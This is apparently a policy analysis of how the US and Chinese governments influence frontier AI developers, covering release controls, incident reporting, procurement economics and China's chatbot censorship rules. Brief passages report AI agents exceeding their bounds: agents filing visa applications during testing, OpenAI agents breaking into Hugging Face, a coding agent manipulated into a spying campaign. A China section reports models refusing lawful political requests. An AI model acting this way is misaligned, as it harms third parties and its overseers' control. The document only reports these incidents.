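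The government got a similar result from OpenAI without an order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that it asked the company to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. OpenAI agreed and shared the partners' names with officials, but called this a short-term step towards wider release. An article in Tech Policy Press calls the whole arrangement a de facto licensing regime. That description seems fair for June, when developers had good reason to think that refusing a request could lead to an order.

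### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In an executive order of 2 June, the administration had also told agencies to design a gentler, voluntary framework in which developers could give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model, according to Compliance Week.

The White House accord of 29 September has no legal force either, though President Trump called it "morally binding". iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the signatories promised internal controls to track what their models can do, teams to run those controls, and the outside auditors and oversight committee for which they set dates in December. None of these promises gives the government a say over who may buy a model.

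On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The Hindustan Times names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who made the case against Anthropic. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Sacks takes part from outside the government.

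Security officials are prominent on that list, and Clayton has called AI a national security issue. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he has also rejected a pause in developing more advanced models. The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the possible consequences of overregulation, which makes the report due at the start of February 2027 if counted from the Force's creation. At its first meeting, it asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of the models themselves, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

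Its most developed idea is incident reporting. The charter reportedly includes the question of whether the law should require AI labs to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards to the government. Clayton said on 17 October that the Force was considering mandatory reporting, and gave the example of Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing (MeriTalk (2026)). Under such a requirement, officials would have received Amazon's findings through a regular channel, but they would still have had to decide how to respond.

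The Force's members have been vaguer about testing before release. Kupor said in October that companies must test their products first, and that the government shouldn't just take their word for the results. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that outside auditors might report to company boards, while officials kept the ability to check and enforce compliance. He didn't propose requiring a government licence for every new model.

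Government advice has also begun to cover the stages before release. On 16 October three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions during training or testing. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, one practice is to start or resume a training run only when the company's senior leadership accepts the risk, which leaves the decision with the company.

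### Where customers could go instead

A customer who lost Fable on 12 June could switch to another American model the same evening. An order against every leading American developer would leave customers with older models, foreign suppliers, or open-weight models, which anyone with the parameters can keep running.

The best open-weight models are still behind. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July, and a week later British and American government institutes published a joint assessment of its hacking ability. Woodward and Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey, summarize the results:

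| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in a browser engine exploited far enough to run the attacker's own code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller gap. On a broader score for writing exploits, K3 reached 32%, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. These figures measure a gap in skill, which doesn't convert neatly into months. The figures cover only hacking, where the authors think the gap is still material. The authors judge that K3 could be a capable substitute for general work.

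Even if each parameter is compressed to half a byte, running K3 takes about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most customers would have to rent access from a hosting company, which a government can regulate. In July there were reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. An association writing for 179 founders and technology companies objected, as did a group that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington. China could also stop its companies from publishing their best models. Neither government can recall copies that customers already have, which is why Woodward and Rogoyski advise other states to download the parameters and keep the hardware to run them.

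Foreign attackers can also get around controls based on nationality. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had tricked the company's coding agent into running much of a spying campaign against about thirty organizations. The group used ordinary commercial accounts, and developers have difficulty knowing who is behind an account. A strict rule may therefore block an allied hospital from using a model without stopping a skilled spy.

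Some commentators expect American companies to lose customers abroad because of the June order. An opinion piece published by CEPA, a research institute focused on US-European relations, argued that European and Asian customers were already looking for less erratic suppliers. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries may turn to Chinese AI. Both claims are plausible, but Anthropic's record share sale later in the year suggests that investors didn't expect customers to leave in large numbers.

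### Can other governments build their own?

After the shutdown, France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis says he thinks the order shouldn't be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, whether or not it was proportionate. But a government that depends on a model needs to know whether it can lose access, which can happen as easily by accident as on purpose.

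Woodward and Rogoyski argue that building a national alternative is only partly feasible for almost every country. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. The cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, a country that matched its competitors' spending and then held its own constant would face competitors spending about twelve times as much two years later.

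Catching up with an older model is much easier. Better methods halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance roughly every eight months. Over three years that is four and a half halvings, so a training run that cost $50 million would cost a little over $2 million at constant hardware prices. A determined government can therefore build last year's model, but the leading companies also use the better methods and keep spending more.

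National AI projects often leave much of a country's dependence on foreign technology in place. About 70% of the projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China to get access to American technology. The European Union plans four or five large computing sites with about 100,000 chips each, but it will have to import the chips.

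Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a cheaper kind of independence for most countries, in which computers under national control run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services. This would cost tens of millions of dollars, or perhaps a few hundred million. The models wouldn't match the best American ones, but they would keep a power company's defences working through another shutdown. They would also weaken any threat to cut a country off, because the country would still have models to use, though worse ones.

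### Does control of release change the next model?

A short delay mostly changes when a developer starts to earn money. If a model sells for a year before a better one replaces it, a 30-day review takes up about 8% of that time, and less if the developer does other launch work during the review. If every competitor waits equally long, no developer loses customers to a rival because of the delay. The developer still has the same reasons to build what customers want.

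An unpredictable ban could do more damage. According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), investment in AI is based on an assumption of rapid adoption, which slow government procedures could undermine. Developers might then train smaller models or, as under a lasting ban on public sales, seek state funding. None of this happened after the Fable order, but the order ended too soon to show whether it would.

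The effect on safeguards is clearer. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams. It did this before any order, so the government isn't responsible for the whole shift, but the June commitments add more staff and compute for work that customers didn't ask for. Anthropic hasn't said how much, and it may be allowed to sell only safer models anyway.

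Developers have little reason to respond by making their models worse at cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, the technique that led to the shutdown was essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and businesses pay for that. Developers are better off improving their models and putting stricter filters on the public versions, as Anthropic did.

The argument is strongest where officials gained a lasting say over who may use a model. After the controls ended, Anthropic still coordinated with the government on which further partners could have Mythos. But Anthropic had already decided to limit Mythos to a list of approved users before Lutnick's letter arrived, so the government gained influence over a list that already existed.

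## Do private developers put state security work ahead of customers without being ordered to?

Security-first development means choosing which AI to build and release first according to what state security work requires, rather than what customers would pay for. A developer might do this voluntarily because its leaders want government money, fear officials or think national defence matters more than sales. If the practice became common, state security interests could replace consumer preferences as the target of AI development without governments buying shares in developers or giving them orders.

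### Government contracts and commercial sales

Anthropic got a two-year Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Google, OpenAI and xAI each got one too, according to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025). The Pentagon may have paid much less than the maximum.

Companies often describe their sales with a "run rate", an unaudited projection. It is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's run rate was about $4 billion in July 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic hits $9B revenue run rate in 2025* (2026), which is a weak source. It had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to an unnamed person familiar with the matter cited by Cyprus Mail (2026).

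Spread over two years, Anthropic's contract was worth at most $100 million a year. That was 2.5% of Anthropic's revenue run rate when it signed and about 0.15% a year later, because its other sales had grown sixteenfold.

The contract is also small compared with actual revenue. Anthropic took in $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, which cites the company's prospectus. Quarterly figures in a prospectus are normally unaudited. That revenue is about $184 million a day, so a year's payments at the contract's ceiling would equal roughly thirteen hours of sales. Anthropic told investors that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. That figure may leave out sales to contractors that use Claude in government work.

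OpenAI's figures are less certain. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) relays a press report of about $10 billion in third-quarter revenue. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) cites unnamed people who put annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in September, also from unnamed sources. By any of these figures, a $100 million contract is a fraction of 1% of annual revenue.

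### What it would cost to become an important customer

If a developer sells C to everyone else, a government that wants to account for a share s of its total sales has to spend

G = s × C / (1 − s).

The table applies this to third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, and ignores the small amount that governments already spend.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to other customers, per year | $67.8 billion | $40 billion |
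| Government spending needed for 10% of sales | $7.5 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Government spending needed for 50% of sales | $67.8 billion | $40 billion |

These sums assume that the developer can serve the government in addition to its existing customers. If it has no spare computing capacity, government work displaces work for other customers and total sales stay the same. The government would then have to spend about $34 billion to account for half of Anthropic's sales.

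The United States could afford to provide 10% of each company's revenue. That would cost about $12 billion a year, or 1.1% of the $1.07 trillion the president requested in the main defence spending bill for fiscal year 2027, as set out in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Providing half of each company's revenue would take about a tenth of that budget every year, which would mean giving up many ships and aircraft.

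The Pentagon has asked for large sums for AI, but little of the money appears to be for buying developers' models. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) describes a $29.5 billion request to build secure data centres and buy supercomputers and chips that the government would own. The Pentagon also wants $53.6 billion for its drone programme, including $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has asked for a one-time payment of roughly another $50 billion for autonomous weapons, which Congress may refuse. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, called two White House directives on AI among the most ambitious in American history but saw funding as the weak point.

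Buying influence this way also became much more expensive in 2026. At the end of 2025, when Anthropic's revenue run rate was $9 billion, a government could have made up 10% of its revenue by spending $1 billion a year. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) contrasts Anthropic, which grew because customers were "lining up to buy", with earlier American giants, many of which grew through acquisitions or government contracts.

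If commercial sales fell, developers could have less to lose by putting state work first. OpenAI is an early test. It missed its internal targets late in 2026, and NTV relays a report that it was on course to use up $45 billion in cash over the year. Its president, Greg Brockman, told employees that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months, and management wanted them to favour projects that would bring in revenue soon. OpenAI was also expanding advertising in ChatGPT, and said annualized revenue from the ads had reached $3 billion, thirty times the yearly ceiling of its Pentagon contract. Financial pressure seems to have pushed OpenAI towards its customers rather than the state, though this is only one company over a few months.

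### Influence that revenue figures miss

Governments can benefit developers without buying anything from them. Officials can speed up or delay some of the permits and electricity that new data centres need. They also decide which foreign companies may buy advanced chips, which protects American developers from some of their rivals. In Washington, OpenAI and Anthropic have supported limits on Chinese open-weight models, and those limits would protect both companies further.

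Cheaper borrowing could be worth more to OpenAI than its Pentagon contract. In November 2025 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that federal loan guarantees could lower the cost of borrowing for AI infrastructure (Grogan 2026, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*). Critics objected, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. But a guarantee that cut the interest rate on $100 billion of borrowing by one percentage point would have saved the company $1 billion a year, ten times the most that the Pentagon contract could bring in. OpenAI has about $750 billion of computing commitments to meet by the end of the decade, so it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with a government that might help.

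Developers also have reason to fear penalties. When Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon broke out, investors had put more than $60 billion into the company, half of it in the previous month (Axios, *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk*, 2026). Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). The government, which provides less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, could therefore endanger much of the rest.

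Fear of punishment doesn't determine what a company builds, though. A fearful developer can accept the military's terms, praise the president or hold back a risky release, and still spend nearly all its compute on products for businesses. To show that a developer puts security work first, we would need evidence that officials' wishes shape its research plan.

Leaders' convictions may matter as much as money or fear. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and an independent trust elects most of the board. The trust is supposed to have expertise in national security as well as AI safety. Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its leaders therefore have more freedom than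 most executives to give up sales for a cause. In 2026 they used that freedom to refuse the Pentagon's terms, though they could also use it to help the state.

### Government purchases that change little

Revenue share can also overstate a government's influence. If an agency buys the same assistant as an insurance company, the developer earns more but has no new reason to change its research. The Pentagon office behind the 2025 awards took what Bowden calls a "commercial-first approach", starting from products that companies already sell. When xAI announced its award, it also said that every federal department could buy its products, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). Much of what those departments do is ordinary office work.

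The 2025 awards included some custom work. Anthropic said it would build prototypes for national security under its agreement, and it already had separate Claude Gov models for national security use. But the developers had made their general models before the Pentagon became a sizeable customer. The early chip industry, by contrast, depended on military buyers before it had a large civilian market.

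A $1 billion government contract for a capability that nobody else wanted could affect Anthropic's research more than $7.5 billion of government spending on its standard products. But the contract would hurt other customers only if it took scarce staff or compute from commercial work.

### Who got the strongest cyber models first

The best candidates for security-first development are the models that companies withheld from the public because of their hacking ability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations, but not ordinary customers, access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, as much as a full year of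 its Pentagon contract could have paid.

Glasswing doesn't seem to have been a response to state demand. If it were, we would expect government agencies to have come first. Officials did get an early briefing, but most of the organizations Anthropic announced were private. Anthropic was also suing the government at the time, although it may have hoped the project would improve relations.

Safety explains more, because a model that can find flaws in most of the world's common software is dangerous if attackers get it before the software's owners fix them. In June, once Anthropic had stronger safeguards, it released Fable 5 to everyone but kept Mythos 5 for approved users. A company would do this if it was worried about misuse and wanted to sell the model as soon as it could.

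Commercial caution would have led to much the same decision. A cyberattack using Mythos could have driven away Anthropic's customers and led to lawsuits, and the company says in its prospectus that the insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Several Glasswing partners were also important to its business, including its investors Amazon and Google. Safety and self-interest both favoured giving defenders a head start, so we can't separate the two motives here.

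The research behind Mythos is better evidence of whom Anthropic was building for than Glasswing's list of partners is. Anthropic said it hadn't specifically trained the model to hack, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, all of which businesses pay for. Glasswing changed who could use the model first, but customers' demand for better coding had probably done more than any security agency to create the model.

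OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra less. On 1 September 2026 it announced that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Two days later it began giving the model to selected organizations, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI planned to let only a small group of testers use the model's full cyber abilities.

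OpenAI had several reasons to be careful. In June it had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, so it knew what officials might want. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and senators and regulators were taking an interest. But OpenAI based the Astra restrictions on its own framework, and ordinary customers soon got a model that could do nearly everything the restrictions didn't cover. A company that put state security first would have had little reason to sell them Astra so quickly.

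OpenAI also planned to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards for approved users through a programme called Daybreak. Hindustan Times reported that by December the company was preparing models customized for new markets, including cybersecurity. Vetted access therefore seems to be turning into a product. Banks and software companies will pay for a model that helps them find security flaws in their own systems, so the state and commercial customers often want the same thing on defensive work. They are more likely to disagree about attack, where a spy agency may want a flaw left open. Neither company's restricted release is evidence that it sided with spy agencies on this.

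### National laboratories and the Genesis Mission

Developers also work with the US Department of Energy, whose 17 national laboratories do research on subjects from fusion to nuclear weapons. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to connect the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform for AI research. The following month the department announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Such memoranda describe planned joint work but normally don't oblige anyone to supply a fixed amount of money, staff or compute.

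Some state security work takes little away from commercial customers. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists from two other weapons laboratories could also use it. Los Alamos supplied the computer, so OpenAI mainly contributed a model it had already trained and some engineers' time. Also in 2025, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory made Claude available to about 10,000 employees, which resembles a sale to any large research organization.

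Other security projects need specialist staff. For example, Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, on a classifier to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. Customers probably wouldn't have paid for this, so it does count as putting security work ahead of what customers want. But the project produced a filter for misuse and didn't change Claude's general abilities.

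The developers haven't published how much compute or staff time these programmes use. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs ran at about $18 billion a year in the first half of 2026, so giving the government 1% of that would mean about $180 million of compute a year. The "significant" amount Anthropic promised officials in June could be larger or smaller. Staff may be scarcer than compute, since only a few people know how to train a leading model. Moving twenty of them to a laboratory project could delay a commercial release.

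The government's own data centres would compete with developers for chips, which could affect customers more than these partnerships do. But the Pentagon's $29.5 billion request equals only about 4% of OpenAI's computing commitments, and a chip in a government data centre may well run a model that a company trained for the market.

### Is the state ever just another buyer?

Grogan argues that in national security the government is never "a buyer among others" because it "constitutes the market". A company can't do classified work until officials approve it, and its employees need individual security clearances, which require background checks. A lower price or better product doesn't remove these requirements. Defence contractors also build systems on these companies' models, and an unreliable model can disrupt every system built on it. Grogan thinks commercial and classified AI will permanently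 separate as a result, with the most important development happening in secret.

Grogan is clearly right that officials decide who may sell to classified programmes, but that doesn't mean they can get whatever they want from the sellers. He notes that the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons a day after rejecting similar ones from Anthropic. He takes this as proof that the real issue was whether a vendor could withdraw its service. It also suggests that the Pentagon needed a capable supplier and was willing to bargain with one. Weeks later, the National Security Agency was using a model from Anthropic, which the Pentagon had excluded.

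The Pentagon has also behaved like a large company that worries about depending on one supplier. Fortune (2026) reports that by June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and said it would use several providers. Grogan's explanation is that a government with only one capable vendor would have no leverage.

Grogan's argument is much weaker outside the national security market. Anthropic's revenue run rate was $19 billion in early March, when the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and it more than tripled by the end of July. Grogan also expected public investors to judge AI developers more harshly than private investors had. Anthropic's shares briefly fell below their listing price, but by early December they were trading 45% above it. A few weeks of trading can't establish what the company is worth, but investors plainly still supported it after it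 lost the state's approval.

Grogan's prediction of a superior classified track is hard to test because he says its results won't appear in public. In his account, though, commercial developers would play a large part. Agencies would take open-weight models that companies had trained on public data and adapt them with classified information. The state would control its copies, but private companies would have built the original models for other reasons.

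xAI is the developer to which Grogan's claim may apply best. SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and SpaceX launches satellites for the US military and provides it with communications through Starlink. SpaceX has told investors that good relations with government agencies are critical to its business, according to Mint. An official who was unhappy with xAI could threaten contracts worth far more to its owner than any sale of Grok, xAI's model, to the Pentagon. SpaceX therefore has a reason to put state work first even where Grok's other customers would pay more, and it could do so without anyone issuing an order.

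## How far does China's government decide what Chinese AI systems do?

American officials have mostly influenced who may use AI models and on what terms. China's government also sets rules for what chatbots may say, and developers must test their models against those rules before offering them to the public, so the state already decides part of how consumer AI behaves in China. What else the state decides is harder to establish, because Chinese law gives officials much more power over AI developers than they are publicly known to have used.

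### The 2023 measures

China's basic rules for chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect that August. Article 4 requires AI services to respect "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of civic virtues. It also bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The measures cover services for the public in China, so they don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad.

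Under Article 17, providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*).

### How a developer gets a chatbot approved

Two technical documents describe the assessment. TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, issued the first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A fuller national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

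The developer first samples each source of training data and must reject any in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then filters the remaining data and checks at least 4,000 items by hand, of which at least 96% must be free of such content.

The standard also requires developers to treat the safety of a model's answers as one of the main measures of its quality during training. It suggests that they write risky test questions, use the results to improve the model, and fine-tune it on examples that human reviewers have approved.

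"Safety" here covers 31 risks. Eight come under socialist values, including terrorism and pornography as well as subversion and separatism. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccuracy and unreliability in sensitive services such as medicine. Developers elsewhere screen for many of the same risks, so most of the list isn't specific to China's political system.

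The developer then runs three tests on the finished model.

| Test | Smallest permitted question bank | Questions sampled | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers safe? | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% contain none of the 31 risks |
| Does the model refuse what it should? | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Does it answer what it should? | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

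The third test stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse every political question. The model may refuse at most 15 of 300 questions, which must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. It therefore has to discuss these subjects without saying anything the first test counts as a violation. TC260 also told developers to steer their models towards "positive" content.

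Finally, the developer writes a report that gives evidence for each requirement. Under the 2024 document, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance sign the report. The developer submits it when filing with the regulator. The regulator's own teams have also audited models, and according to a Carnegie Endowment report that Pan and Xu quote, those audits focused strongly on politically sensitive questions.

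After launch, developers should update their list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords every week and their test questions every month. They must reassess the model after a major update and suspend users who keep entering prohibited content.

Many companies complete this process. The regulator counted 238 services that did so in 2024, and by November 2025 the total was 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS, a European institute for Asian studies. It isn't clear how strictly officials enforce the details. The 2025 standard puts the refusal thresholds in a reference appendix, and the American research centre that translated it doubts that the tougher demands are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

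### Companion chatbots

On 15 July 2026 China introduced separate rules for human-like interaction services, such as chatbots that imitate a friend or partner. The regulator's draft of December 2025 would have required these services to remind users to take a break after two hours and to bring in a human when someone talked about suicide. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents ahead of the rules.

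Some customers evidently wanted those agents, so the state overrode consumer demand here. But the draft was largely about addiction and psychological harm, and a government with no foreign rival could have written much the same rules.

### How much Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models, four from China and five from the United States, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations, in Chinese and usually also in English. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused to answer about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3% of the time.

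Some of the answers were also false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. A wrong answer may be an ordinary mistake by a model trained on little text about the subject, but censorship can also cause such mistakes by keeping that text out of the training data.

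The gap was much smaller on the 30 least sensitive questions. It should have been similar there if the cause were Chinese users wanting chatbots to be less political, or Chinese companies having weaker technology. ChatGLM, which refused least, was also the only Chinese model in the study from before the 2023 measures took effect. That is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, though ChatGLM also differed in coming out of a university. Pan and Xu say their study can't establish that regulation was the cause.

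Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a more precise test. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then made versions of each that differed only in the place names and the word for the government. Some requests were about expressing an opinion and others about organizing people, and the activity could support or oppose the government. In English, the four main Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) refused 86.1% of requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organizing a petition in a Canadian city but refused to do so for a Chinese one.

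The Chinese models also refused 53.7% of requests for help organizing in support of the government, compared with 41.7% of requests that only criticized it. This resembles an older finding about Chinese social media, where censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that might lead people to act together. A company that only wanted to flatter the government would have little reason to refuse to help its supporters organize.

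American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern, refusing 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign democracy. Refusing requests about China therefore doesn't prove that a government told the developer what to do. The researchers also compared refusals of political requests with refusals of other harmful ones. The Chinese models seemed more cautious about politics in particular, but the difference could easily have been chance, and it disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models.

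When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about foreign countries shrank to roughly 20 percentage points. This was partly because the models deflected in 23% of their answers, compared with 2% in English, for example by directing the user to official channels. A rule that penalizes both forbidden content and excessive refusal would encourage deflection, though the study can't show that it did.

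### Training or filters?

A chatbot may refuse because its developer trained it to, or because separate software blocks the question or the answer. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) looked for the second kind by intercepting the traffic between five Chinese chat services and a user's browser. In March 2025 they tried 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and repeated each of the resulting 240 versions five times.

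| Service | Versions blocked at least once, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Baidu Chat | 186 |
| Kimi | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 88 |
| Qwen | 62 |
| Doubao | 14 |

Sometimes a service blocked an answer after the model had given it. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the model named Xi Jinping, and the service then replaced the answer with a warning about inappropriate content. Services were very consistent in filtering questions but less so in filtering answers. Of 349 cases in which a service blocked the answer to a version of a question, only 29 recurred in all five attempts.

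These filters can also affect studies that bypass the consumer app. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, an audit of DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics, found that DeepSeek's interface for programmers sometimes returned an error message instead of an answer. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by the platform as refusals, so their figures don't distinguish refusals caused by training from those caused by filtering.

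Other evidence also suggests that training plays a part. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Perplexity was running the published parameters itself, without DeepSeek's filters, so it would not have needed to retrain the model if filters alone had caused the avoidance. According to Pan and Xu, the regulator also reported in 2025 that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources during an enforcement campaign.

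Chinese state media can also influence foreign models. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found more than three million Chinese-language documents in a public training dataset, and signs that several American models had learned distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media. The Chinese government controls much of the Chinese text available to the companies that trained those models, though it doesn't control the companies themselves.

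### What the state could require, and what it is known to have done

China's other powers over developers could matter more than its content rules, but there is much less evidence of how officials use them.

Military-civil fusion is a national policy of sharing technology, facilities and people between civilian industry and the armed forces. It gives private companies reasons to do military work, but it doesn't show which companies have done it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* claims there is no evidence that Chinese AI labs have been deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex. However, Reuters reported in June 2025 that a senior US official had accused DeepSeek of willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. The official was unnamed and worked for a rival government, so the accusation justifies suspicion but not much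 more.

The Chinese army also doesn't need a developer's cooperation to use an open-weight model. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the army had adapted Llama, a model from the American company Meta, for military purposes.

The state also holds small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and Doubao, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. A state fund later took a similar stake in a media subsidiary of Alibaba, which makes Qwen. A 1% stake with a board seat can give a government more influence than the 10% of Intel that Washington bought without a board seat. However, these stakes are in companies that run online media, and no public record shows a state-appointed director deciding how engineers train a model.

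The National Intelligence Law of 2017 tells organizations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work in accordance with the law. Many Western officials read this as a duty to do whatever the intelligence services ask. Chinese officials answer that the law also protects people's lawful rights, but a company would have little hope of persuading a Chinese court to overrule the security services. No case is publicly known of officials using the law to make a developer change a model. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the article that requires this cooperation also requires people to keep intelligence work secret. A Chinese developer couldn't publicize such a demand the way Anthropic publicized the Pentagon's.

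The evidence of interference is better for chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large Chinese technology companies to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A month earlier, it had reported that officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. Technical problems forced DeepSeek back to Nvidia's and delayed the model, according to people familiar with the matter. If these reports are right, the government put independence from American suppliers ahead of getting customers a better model sooner.

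The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal secrets. This suggests that the government regards their knowledge as a strategic asset, but it isn't evidence of what officials want them to build.

### Competition for customers

Chinese developers still behave much like companies competing for buyers. In early 2025, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output from its R1 model, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, according to Ablove and colleagues. They also cite a count of more than 600 million individual users in China in 2024, spread across 188 approved providers. If the state had replaced customers as the target of development, it wouldn't need so many companies selling similar assistants at low prices.

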